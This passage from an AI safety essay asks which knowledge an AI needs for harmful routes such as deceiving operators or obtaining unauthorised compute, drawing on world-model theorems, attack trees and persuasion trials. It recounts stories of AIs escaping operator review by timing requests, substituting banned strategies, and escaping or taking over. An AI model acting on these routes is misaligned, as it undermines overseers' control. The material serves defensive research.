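Real strategies rarely have to work every time. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) ask how much of the principle still holds when an agent only has to succeed with a certain probability. In their example, Alice and Bob should fire at the same moment, but the network loses each message with probability 0.1. When Alice fires, the probability that Bob is firing too must be at least 0.95.

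Alice sends Bob two messages and then fires no matter what. Bob fires if he receives at least one of them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, so the pair meets the requirement. Bob also sends Alice a message beforehand saying whether he will fire. With probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, both of Alice's messages are lost and Bob's "no" gets through. Alice then fires even though she is certain that Bob will not. A plan that is good enough overall can therefore include actions that the agent knows will fail.

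Zamir and Moses prove that the agent's average belief still has to match its success rate. Alice receives a "yes" with probability 0.891 and is then certain that Bob will fire. She receives no reply with probability 0.1, and her belief is then 0.99. Her average belief when she fires is

0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99,

which is exactly how often Bob fires with her. The result depends on an independence condition linking the action and the fact, which Zamir and Moses think holds in most practical cases.

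For very reliable agents, this is close to the original principle. If an agent succeeds with probability 1 − e², then in at least a fraction 1 − e of the cases in which it acts, its confidence that the condition holds is at least 1 − e. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time, e is 0.1, so it must be at least 90 percent confident in at least 90 percent of those cases. If it succeeds 50 percent of the time, it need only be about 29 percent confident in about 29 percent of them.

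An AI may need to know very little to run a successful scam. Suppose it sends the same false message to a million people and one in a thousand sends money. The probability it assigns to a given recipient paying has to average only 0.001, and it can know nothing about any individual recipient.

An AI can misbehave mostly outside tests without being able to recognize them. If one situation in a hundred is a test and the AI misbehaves in every situation, 99 percent of its bad actions will take place outside tests. An observer would infer that the AI was 99 percent confident it was not being tested, even if it had no concept of a test. Developers who rely on tests that the AI cannot distinguish from other situations therefore also need to give a single failed test serious consequences, such as withdrawing the system.

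### Plans that need no facts, and plans that find them

Some plans work even if the agent doesn't know certain facts about its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes an agent on a line of five positions that can move left or right. Each move may fail and leave the agent where it is. If its goal is to reach the middle eventually, it can keep trying to move toward the middle, and it will get there with probability 1 as long as each move has some chance of success. The agent needs to know which way the middle is, but not how often its moves fail.

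With a different goal, the failure rates matter. Suppose the agent must reach either end of the line and then be in the middle at the very next step. Moving left from the left end, or right from the right end, takes it back to the middle if the move succeeds, but it has only one attempt. It should go to the left end if moves to the left succeed more often, and otherwise to the right end. To choose, it needs to know only which move is more reliable, not how reliable either one is.

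Persistence can replace knowledge in harmful plans too. A program that can try passwords without limit does not need to know the password. Developers can make that knowledge necessary again by limiting the number of attempts.

Other plans include steps for finding out what the agent doesn't yet know. Lochbaum analyses a dialogue in which an expert tells an apprentice to remove the flywheel of an air compressor. The apprentice asks how, and the expert tells him to loosen two screws and pull the flywheel off. The apprentice finds only one screw and asks where the other is. He starts without the recipe or one of the parameters, and learns both as he works. Lochbaum treats these questions as smaller plans that serve the larger one.

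The apprentice does not violate Moses's principle, because he knows what he needs to know by the time he removes the flywheel. Similarly, on an ordinary day the cash machine does not need to store Alice's balance in advance, because it can get it from the bank. Moses's principle concerns what an agent knows when it acts, while data filtering controls only what a system knows when its training ends. If the system can look things up between those two times, filtering may only delay the action.

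### Long plans and world models

These results concern single conditions, such as whether a customer has enough money. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent that is good at many tasks must know how its environment works in general. They challenge the view, made famous by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal one.

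Researchers use *world model* for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues describe an environment as a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and each action has some probability of leading to each possible next state. For Richens and colleagues, a world model is any approximation of these *transition probabilities* with a known limit on its error. They assume that the agent sees the complete state, can get from any state to any other and does not choose at random, and that the probabilities never change.

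The agent in the theorem receives goals made up of sub-goals that it must achieve in order. Goals can also contain alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to judge which is more likely to succeed. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The failure rate, d, is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success can fall short of the best possible agent's. If d is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent achieves it at least 40% of the time.

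Theorem 1 is that if an agent has a failure rate of at most d on all goals of depth up to n, an observer can estimate every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))].

If P = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the bound at n = 2 is √(0.5 / 0.8), or about 0.79. This is useless, since an observer who guessed 0.5 for every probability would never be wrong by more than 0.5. At n = 101 the bound is √(0.5 / 80), or about 0.08, so the estimate must lie between about 0.42 and 0.58.

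In the proof, an observer wants to know how often a certain action, taken in a certain state, leads to a certain result, so it makes the agent bet on the answer. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways, and the agent's first move commits it to one of them. In both cases, the agent must then return to the state and try the action ten times. It wins with the first option if at most k attempts produce the result, and with the second if more than k do.

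If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes in ten attempts is 0.35 and the chance of more than six is 0.65, so at k = 6 the agent bets on "more than six." At k = 7, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so it bets on "at most seven." The observer sees the switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 has to switch at the same point, because at both values of k the worse bet is less than 80 percent as likely to succeed as the better one. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, since each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first move takes one.

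Even a poor agent reveals a great deal if its goals are long enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error bound for P = 0.5 still falls to about 0.08 at a depth of 801. The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.01, with a failure rate of 0.2 and a depth of 101, it is about 0.016, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. If overseers stepped in only once in a hundred times, an agent could therefore be competent at long goals without knowing that overseers existed.

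Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then used the method to recover the transition probabilities. With the least training and goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171. With the most training and goals of depth 200 or more, it was about 0.031. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents already used explicit world models to plan, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, not that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

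Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. They also distinguish their result from the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. In their view, the older theorem shows only that a certain kind of ideal controller does not act at random. Such a controller could take the same action in every state, so it need not be a model of the system.

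Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. For the latter, he needs the failure rate to be below one half, and the betting procedure suggests why. An agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and then pursued its choice as well as possible, would win half the time on average. Even the best possible agent could at most win every time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate relative to the best possible agent would be at most one half, even though its choice of bet would reveal nothing about the probabilities.

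### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound in Theorem 1 is not useful for very short goals, so it leaves open whether agents that pursue them need a world model. Richens and colleagues settle this in Theorem 2, which covers agents that care only about the state immediately after their first action. They call these agents *myopic*, a word Hubinger uses in a different sense. An observer who sees all of a perfect myopic agent's choices cannot use them to narrow down any transition probability.

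The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, whatever the chance of any particular result. So whatever choices an observer sees, each transition probability could still have any value from 0 to 1.

Such an agent may still need to know which action is best. Suppose an AI must choose between two subject lines for a fraudulent email, and its only aim is to get the recipient to open it. It would make the same choice whether the chances of the email being opened were 6 and 5 percent or 60 and 50 percent. It only needs to know which subject line is more likely to work, and it could have copied that ranking from someone else's records.

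Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much such choices reveal. They find the goals in Theorem 1 unnatural, and study an agent that maximises a single reward instead. Its policy is a list that gives one action for each state. If there are S states and A actions, knowing which policy is best gives an observer who started out completely ignorant exactly

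S × log₂(A) bits

of information about the environment. For 10 states and 4 actions, this is 10 × 2 = 20 bits.

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible policies. If one policy is best in some environment, swapping the effects of the actions produces another environment in which a different policy is best. By symmetry, each policy is equally likely to be the best one before the observer has learned anything. Exact ties are too rare to affect the result. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to about a millionth of what they were, which is 20 bits of information because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

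The result holds for any reward that varies between states. It even holds for agents that look only one step ahead, if they might start in any state. This does not contradict Theorem 2, because the observer can learn from the 20 bits which action is best in each state without being able to put limits on any single probability.

Twenty bits is also very little compared with a complete description of this environment, which takes 360 separate probabilities (10 states × 4 actions × 9, since the tenth probability in each set follows from the others). The policy is like the answer key to a ten-question test with four options per question, and someone who had memorised the key would get full marks without understanding the subject. Harwood and colleagues prove the result only for perfect agents that have no memory, see the complete state and never act at random. How much an imperfect policy reveals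 is still an open question.

### What a long plan has to model

Theorem 1 is mostly discouraging for developers who want to leave knowledge out of a competent agent. Suppose the transit planner could reliably achieve many different long goals that depend on what passengers do. If the theorem's assumptions held, the planner's choices would contain a fairly accurate model of how passengers respond, whatever its developers had filtered out. A real city is not a small, unchanging system that the planner can see completely, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but it suggests the same conclusion as Kumar and Garrabrant's concession about systems for human use.

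The theorem is more reassuring about environments that a system has never had to deal with. A system with no useful model of people should be unable to reliably carry out long, varied plans that depend on how people react. But the theorem applies only to systems that are skilled at a whole range of goals. A system with one fixed plan could follow a memorised recipe, which might work without a general model if it suited the environment.

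These results don't show which categories of facts an AI must know, because their states and actions aren't labeled "psychology" or "computing." If an AI learns that a certain message leads to an open door 70 percent of the time, it has learned a transition probability that happens to describe a person. A plan to get money by breaking into servers passes through different states from a plan to get it by persuading an accountant, so each requires a model of its own part of the world, which prerequisite analysis still has to identify.

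The theorems also leave out many actions that are short or succeed by luck. A false statement to one user can do harm without a long plan, and so can a mass mailing that nearly always fails. Training can also give a system the right response without the facts that explain why that response works.

An agent can need more knowledge to adapt to a new environment than to pursue a new goal. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Suppose two things always change together. As long as that pattern continues, an agent can achieve new goals without knowing which one causes the other. If someone intervenes and breaks the pattern, the agent needs to know the cause. An AI that learned in a sandbox and later tried to seize resources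 outside it might find many such patterns broken, so missing causal knowledge could stop it even if it had planned well in the sandbox.

The betting procedure could, in principle, also help developers check whether an exclusion has worked. They could give a domain-restricted system either-or goals about how people react and see whether its choices follow the true probabilities. If they consistently did, the system would have a human model, regardless of where it learned it. If they didn't, that would be much weaker evidence that the system lacked one. Richens and colleagues note that the method can underestimate what an agent knows, for instance when the agent plans badly. A system that deliberately bet badly would also look ignorant.

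## Choosing what to exclude when one strategy can replace another

Each category in the table of strategies is "necessary" only under certain conditions, so developers choosing what to exclude usually have to consider all the strategies together. Security engineers face the same problem with burglars and hackers, and the engineers' methods apply fairly well here.

### Trees of ANDs and ORs

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts an attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it underneath. In its example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting the safe open, learning the combination, or having installed the safe badly in the first place. Any one of these is enough, so the diagram joins them with OR. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the burglar must both get the owner to say it and be listening, so those two steps are joined with AND.

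Schneier illustrates substitution by attaching invented prices to the branches. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the safe's owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes hiring thugs to threaten the person, which costs $60,000. Making bribery $60,000 more expensive therefore makes burglary only $40,000 more expensive.

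Engineers drew similar diagrams for accidents long before Schneier drew them for attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, trace the idea to *fault trees*, which have a failure at the top instead of an attacker's goal. They also prove that any attack tree reduces to a list of alternative attacks, mainly by rewriting "A, and either B or C" as "either A and B, or A and C." Their example tree, for getting a free lunch, reduces to six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and sneak out through the bathroom window.

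Developers can therefore draw the tree for a harmful end however they like, because only the list matters. If the items at the bottom of the tree are knowledge categories, each entry in the list is a *sufficient set*, a minimal collection of categories that makes a route possible.

### Blocking every route

A necessary category appears in every sufficient set, so if one exists, developers can remove it alone. Otherwise they need to remove a *blocking set*, which contains at least one category from each sufficient set and is known in mathematics as a *hitting set*. A blocking set is minimal if restoring any one of its categories would make at least one sufficient set complete again.

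Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, study the same problem for computer networks. In their example, an intruder wants full control of a machine that runs a database and has four kinds of attack available. Their software finds every sequence of attacks that reaches this goal. Three of the four kinds are necessary. The fourth, which exploits a flaw in a remote login service, is necessary only if the intruder must avoid setting off an alarm. Whether an AI needs a category of knowledge to cause harm can likewise depend on how developers word the harmful goal.

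An analyst can check whether a proposed set of removals works by deleting those attacks from the graph and seeing whether the intruder can still reach the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest set that works is much harder. Jha and colleagues showed in earlier work that this problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In the 2002 paper, they prove that it is equivalent to finding the smallest hitting set.

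When developers choose which knowledge categories to exclude, overlooking a strategy is probably a bigger problem than the difficulty of finding the best collection. Five categories give only 32 possible collections, which a person can check by hand. Fifty would give more than a quadrillion, but developers are unlikely to need the very best one when their estimates of each exclusion's drawbacks are rough anyway. Overlooked strategies are harder to rule out. The attack graph covers every attack that is possible in the model of the network, because the model has a limited number of states and written rules for moving between them. Nobody has a comparable model of all the ways an AI could mislead a person. For attack trees, Schneier advises thinking of every attack one can, showing the tree to someone else, and repeating this, possibly for months. He admits there is always a chance that an attack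 has been forgotten.

### A worked example

Suppose the harmful end is that an AI obtains more computing power than its operators granted. The routes and numbers here are invented. The developers think of three routes:

- persuading an operator, which requires knowledge of human minds and overseers;
- taking over other machines, which requires knowledge of the system's own situation and computing systems;
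- buying capacity, which requires knowledge of computing systems and of the economy and institutions.

No category appears in all three, so none is necessary. Computing comes closest, but a system that knew nothing about computing could still persuade an operator. The developers estimate how much usefulness the system would lose without each category: 4 points for human minds, 5 for overseers, 3 for computing systems, 2 for its own situation and 2 for the economy and institutions. There are four minimal blocking sets:

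| Categories removed | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|
| Human minds, computing systems | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Overseers, computing systems | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Human minds, own situation, economy and institutions | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 |
| Overseers, own situation, economy and institutions | 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 |

Removing knowledge of human minds and computing systems gives the lowest total, because removing computing blocks both takeovers and purchases. Developers who dealt with the routes one at a time would miss this. They would remove knowledge of human minds to block persuasion (4), the system's own situation to block takeovers (2) and the economy to block purchases (2), for a total of 8. Mauw and Oostdijk note more generally that the cost of defending against every attack is one of the few natural quantities that an analyst cannot reliably calculate by working up an attack tree branch by branch.

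Suppose the developers overlooked a fourth route, in which the system trades with an overseer, offering valuable work in return for access to more machines. This route requires knowledge of overseers and of the economy, because the system must know that someone controls the access and what the work is worth. The system does not need to exploit any weakness in the overseer's reasoning, because both sides gain.

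The developers' choice now fails because it removed neither category. Two blocking sets tie for the smallest loss of usefulness, at 8 points each. One removes overseers and computing systems, and the other removes human minds, the system's own situation and the economy. Developers who have already built a system without knowledge of human minds and computing systems could also remove the economy, but they would then have given up 9 points, 1 more than if they had known about all four routes from the start.

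Jha and colleagues offer a shortcut for larger problems. At each step, the analyst removes whatever appears in the most routes that are still open. With the original three routes, this means removing computing first and then either human minds or overseers, which gives a smallest possible blocking set. With the fourth route added, computing, overseers and the economy each appear in two routes, so the analyst could start with any of them. Starting with the economy leads to three removals, although two would be enough. Jha and colleagues prove a limit on how many removals the method can require. In this example the limit is one and a half times the smallest number, so three is the worst possible result. The method counts categories and ignores how much is lost by removing each one.

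Some routes have no blocking set. If the operators forgot to set a limit, the system might get more computing power by running its usual command more often. This requires only knowledge that the system needs for its job. If we count only the categories that the developers could leave out, the route's sufficient set is empty. The developers would have to close the route by other means, such as a quota.

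### Exclusions that sometimes fail

In practice, developers can rarely be certain that an exclusion has worked. Suppose that each of the three original routes is blocked with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are blocked is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

so there is a 27 percent chance that at least one is open. With seven such routes, it would be more likely than not that at least one was open.

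The routes in the example are not independent, because removing computing blocks two of them. If removing computing and removing human minds each work independently with probability 0.9, all three routes are blocked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. More generally, if each of three routes is blocked with probability 0.9, the chance that all are blocked ranges from 0.7, when no two exclusions fail together, to 0.9, when all three only fail together, for instance because the system gets access to the internet and can look everything up.

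Developers could also remove more than they strictly need to. If they removed all five categories, at a cost of 16, persuasion would stay open only if the removals of human minds and overseers both failed, which has a probability of 0.01. Takeovers and purchases would both be blocked if the removal of computing worked, or if it failed but the other two removals worked:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.981.

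The chance of blocking all three routes would then rise from 0.81 to 0.99 × 0.981, or about 0.97. But the developers would have given up more than twice as much usefulness, and a system that knew nothing in any of the five categories might be of little use.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

All of these calculations assume that a system will use a route if one is open. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we should expect this. His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage, but as it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for administering heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They ban a list of drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. They ban it from administering any such drug, and it plans to build a separate machine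 to do so, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin.

The programmers penalise each of these in turn, and the AI goes back to the garbage. When it becomes more capable still, it considers altering people's brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates. By then, the programmers can no longer edit its goal. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* attributes this pattern to the AI's goal, which a ban doesn't change. The banned behaviour probably scored highly on that goal, so a very similar behaviour is likely to score highly too.

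Arbital lists three conditions for the problem. The AI must be searching for whatever best meets some standard. The search must cover a domain with too many options for anyone to describe all the relevant ones. And the programmers must be unable to define exactly what they value, since otherwise they could tell the AI to avoid everything of low value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because the board has only nine squares. If an AI avoids playing in the centre, anyone can check that no other square can substitute for it.

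As evidence from real life, Arbital points to people who obey only the letter of the law. When authorities ban a profitable practice, these people often move to one that is barely legal. Unlike studies of crime and terrorism, Arbital gives no figures for how often this happens.

The problem in this story is less of a threat when developers leave out knowledge instead of banning actions. Each penalty covers one plan, but nearly all of the AI's plans rely on knowing that certain chemicals make people feel good. A system without that knowledge could not come up with the plans involving heroin, cocaine, the new drug or the advertising campaign. Similar strategies usually need similar facts, so excluding the knowledge behind one strategy should often block others like it. The strategies that remain will tend to be quite different from the blocked ones, as trading with an overseer is different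 from breaking into a machine, and they may also be harder for developers to foresee.

Excluding knowledge of the brain would not always be possible. In the story, the AI's goal is defined in terms of states of the human brain, so the AI must know something about brains to have the goal at all. Arbital suggests that AIs should use only strategies from categories that people have approved, instead of avoiding a list of forbidden ones. Hubinger's STEM AI proposal applies much the same idea to the subjects an AI thinks about.

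A commenter on the entry largely agrees with the argument but doubts that it matters much in practice. The commenter thinks that a system that maximises a stated goal subject to a list of exceptions looks "totally doomed," and that sensible developers will not build one. According to the reply, the problem affects any system that picks the best option from a large range when its developers cannot specify precisely what "best" should mean, whether or not anyone writes a list of exceptions. One proposed alternative is an AI that chooses the actions people would approve of, but according to the reply it would at some point make this kind of choice too. Prerequisite analysis can leave the dispute open because it already assumes harmful aims.

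### Deep deceptiveness

Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, extends the argument from what a system does to what it thinks. In his story, developers have trained an AI to drop any thought that leads toward deceiving its operators. The AI sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory, where human operators take time to read long instructions and often throw them away. The developers left the discarded requests out of the AI's memory so that it would not learn to resist interruptions. It remembers only the delays, which get much worse as the instructions get longer. From these it estimates a more than 1 percent chance that its next request will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

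The AI tries to find out what causes the delays. It discovers that new kinds of instructions take longer, and that delays are linked to the sort of questions the operators ask that day. Whenever it gets close to the explanation, its training stops the thought. Another part of the AI notices that work has stalled and translates the problem into a more abstract form, which has often helped before. It draws a graph, like those it uses for strategy games and network routing, that includes the operators and how carefully each one tends to check. Searching the graph produces a plan to wait for a certain weekday and send the long request after about a dozen much smaller ones. The AI has found a way around its operators' review without having a thought that its training would have stopped.

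Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect real AIs to think like this. He argues that if deceiving the operators would serve an AI's aims, that is a fact about the world, and a system good at discovering useful facts has many ways of finding it. Developers cannot remove general habits such as looking at a problem from another angle without crippling the system. *Thoughts on solving deep deception*, a response to Soares, makes part of this point more simply by saying that someone can do things that mislead another person without thinking about how to deceive them.

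In the story, training suppressed the AI's thoughts about its operators but left its information about them intact, so the story does not directly show that excluding knowledge fails. Without any record of the operators or of past delays, the AI would have had nothing to put in the graph. But to exclude those records, the developers would have had to recognise that response times are information about overseers. Someone filtering out documents about human supervision could easily leave the laboratory's logs in place, and the system could infer from the logs what it would have learned from the documents. Developers therefore have to treat facts a system can infer as facts it knows.

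The missing knowledge also made the AI in the story fear a 200-year lockup. It had no memory of operators simply throwing away a long request, and if it had known they would do only that, it would have had less reason to avoid the delay. Excluding knowledge can therefore give a system a reason to do something harmful, and a list of what each route requires would not show this.

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the nearest strategy that training had not blocked would be a translation into graphs and not "something far more mundane." Soares agreed that the question was fair. An ordinary system might split a long request into several short ones. That would make the story less strange without weakening its point much, since the shorter requests might also get past the review. Xu also said that people who want honest AIs mostly hope to train them to report their own reasoning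 faithfully, rather than only penalise deception. Soares replied that shallow attempts to train faithful reporting would run into a similar problem, because the AI's honesty might not keep up with its capabilities.

Soares sees at least two solutions. Developers could make it untrue that deceiving the operators would help the AI, in which case the AI could freely consider the idea. Or they could ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that reveals the advantage. Leaving out knowledge is a version of the second solution, which Soares thinks is possible but requires developers to understand the AI's thinking very well.

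### Many ways to a catastrophe

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala applies the OR to whole catastrophe scenarios. He thinks discussion has concentrated too much on one, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics are right that such a detailed scenario is unlikely, but the risk depends on whether any one of many happens. An AI might also be dangerous without being better than people at everything, if it were good enough at manipulation, cyberwarfare, biological warfare or something nobody has thought of yet.

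The summary table in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) lists nine sources of capability at its most detailed level, nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy, two levels of strategic advantage, and a choice between one AI and several. These give 324 combinations, although some of them may make little sense. The scenarios are also not mutually exclusive. Sotala notes that an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power could later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

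The ways an AI could gain autonomy matter most when choosing what to exclude. An AI might escape by manipulating people or by exploiting a technical weakness. Its owners might also release it for profit, to commit a crime, on ethical grounds, out of desperation, or because they were confident it was safe. Or an AI might officially only advise a company, but be right so often that no employee would risk going against it. An AI needs no special knowledge to get free if someone else releases it, so developers can't prevent a release by excluding knowledge.

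Excluding knowledge may still block what an AI could do after its release. A freed AI that intended to start an epidemic would need knowledge of biology, so this route would require both release and capability. Exclusion helps less in Sotala's gradual takeover, in which companies and governments hand over one function after another until people depend on AI systems. Those systems gain power through the same knowledge they need to do their jobs.

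A long list of scenarios can make a catastrophe seem more likely than it is, because the scenarios may depend on the same event. Suppose three scenarios each have a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. If all three require the same earlier event, which also has a probability of 0.1, the chance is only 0.1.

A fault tree shows which conditions the scenarios share. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum built one for catastrophes caused by a superintelligent AI. It combines events inside the AI with people's decisions about research and management, and includes points at which people could intervene. Their model concentrates on AIs that become superintelligent by repeatedly improving themselves, so stopping self-improvement would block every route in it. But this follows from the subject they chose. A catastrophe could also happen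 without self-improvement, as in Sotala's gradual takeover.

### When a system has few alternatives

Arguments from substitution are strongest for systems that can find the remaining routes and carry them out, which a weak system may be unable to do. Schneier makes a similar point that someone worried only about attacks by bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail. If a system in the worked example could only buy capacity, developers could block that route by removing knowledge of the economy, losing 2 points of usefulness instead of 7.

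This shortcut works only while the system stays weak. In the heroin story, the bans hold until the AI becomes slightly more capable and thinks of new options. Soares likewise warns that simple training against deception may work on an early system, but that would be little evidence that it will work on a later one. A system may also not have to discover a route if its training data describe one. Developers who rely on a system's limited abilities therefore have to review their list of routes after each upgrade, including each new tool.

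Routes can also share a bottleneck, so a single exclusion can block many of them. Jha and colleagues' intruder had several ways through the network, but all of them used the same three attacks, so fixing the flaw behind any one of those attacks would have protected the database. A bottleneck can also be something other than knowledge. An AI has to send data out to use machines elsewhere, so a strict limit on outgoing data could hinder both buying computing capacity and taking over machines, whatever the AI knew. The limit would be less effective against persuasion, because an operator the AI had persuaded could raise it.

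As with necessary categories, one overlooked route can disprove the claim that all routes share a bottleneck. Looking for bottlenecks is still sensible when the list of routes may be incomplete, because if all ten known routes use the same category, there is a fair chance that an unknown eleventh does too. In the worked example, only two of the three known routes used computing, so there was less reason to expect that removing it would block a fourth.

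### What people give up when a system cannot model them

The only drawback included in the worked example is lost usefulness. Excluding knowledge of people may also make a system harder to supervise. Scott Garrabrant, who had joined Kumar in arguing for leaving out human models, debated this with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in February 2021.

Garrabrant's main reason for the exclusion had changed since 2019. He now emphasised how hard it is to see what a system is doing. He thought that after 20 years of serious effort, people might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them to manipulate them. A rule against all thoughts about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulative ones.

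Shah replied that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. A system that does physics needs little information about them, while one that does marketing needs a lot. Garrabrant pointed out that it also depends on whether people train the system by judging only its results or also the reasoning behind them. To do well when people judge its reasoning, a system has to learn something about how those people think. Shah agreed, and guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, a figure he said he had made up, but a marketing system only about 1 percent more.

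Shah objected that keeping human models out of a physics system would mean giving up another safeguard. Developers would have to stop giving the system feedback on its reasoning. They would then lose much of their oversight of how it thinks, and Shah thought such oversight could make AI much safer. The system would have to discover its own ways of reasoning by something like evolution, and these might be strange and hard to follow.

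Garrabrant accepted that this was a real drawback. He considered the two dangers different in kind and was not sure which was worse, so he wanted researchers to work on both approaches. He thought avoiding human models had received far less attention. Shah preferred to work on oversight. He loosely estimated that, as part of an overall plan, oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as avoiding human models. He still favoured steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

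Shah's view also depended on how capable the system was. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat more intelligent than people would be safer without human models, because it would have trouble carrying out a plan against people it did not understand. He worried more about a far more capable system. If it had goals, it would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people quickly and turn against them, so an exclusion made before training would offer little protection.

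Shah had made another objection in a written reply to the 2019 argument. He wrote that the most useful systems are the ones that have the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. A system with enough of that information understands people very well, so leaving out human models also limits how useful the system can become. He thought developers could accept this limit only under unusual conditions, such as very strong international coordination or one developer having a large lead over the rest.

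In the worked example, every minimal blocking set contains either human minds or overseers, because persuasion requires both and blocking it means removing at least one. If removing either adds a 3-point penalty for lost oversight, the lowest total penalty rises from 7 to 10, and the total for every other set also rises by 3. The same set still has the lowest penalty, but developers may no longer want to use any of them.

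They could instead remove only computing, at a cost of 3, and rely on oversight for the rest. This would leave open persuasion and the trade they had overlooked, both of which depend on a person who could notice and refuse. Garrabrant would expect that person to find it very hard to tell an honest request from a manipulative one. Shah was more optimistic, and if he is right, removing only computing may be the better choice.

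## Persuasion trials that remove one ingredient at a time

Several large trials help test the worked example's assumption that an AI needs knowledge of human minds to persuade its operator. In each, researchers had AI systems try to change people's minds, and varied what information the systems had about those people or which kinds of argument they could use.

The "human minds" category combines two kinds of knowledge that the trials separate. One is knowledge of an individual, such as her age, politics or reasons for a belief, and the other is knowledge of how people in general usually think and react, for example that they tend to resent being lectured. A persuader also draws on knowledge of the subject, such as the temperature at which steel loses its strength. Researchers can easily withhold facts about an individual, and they can tell a model not to use facts about the subject. None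 of these trials removed a model's knowledge of people in general.

### Giving the model facts about the person

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the trials, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. The effect of a conversation is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

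Some of the models received information about the participant. In the simplest version, the researchers added the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it to the model's instructions. In others, they also trained models on this information and nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. Across all versions, personal information made a conversation 0.43 points more persuasive (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal information accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Models without this information could still learn about participants from what they wrote during the conversation.

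Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger benefit. They had 900 people in the United States hold ten-minute online debates with another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2 percent higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than those who debated a person without it (interval 26.0 to 160.7). For GPT-4 without the information, the odds were 21.9 percent higher, but the interval was −16.2 to 77.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the information than without it.

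The paper originally concluded that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal information than without. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error in that comparison in *Author Correction* (September 2026). The corrected odds are 48.7 percent higher with the information, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 percent. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit and with odds more than twice as high.

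The studies also differ in what they compared. The 81.2 percent figure compares GPT-4 with the information to a person without it, so both the debater and the information differ, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without information. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, enough to detect only a large benefit, while Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of conversations.

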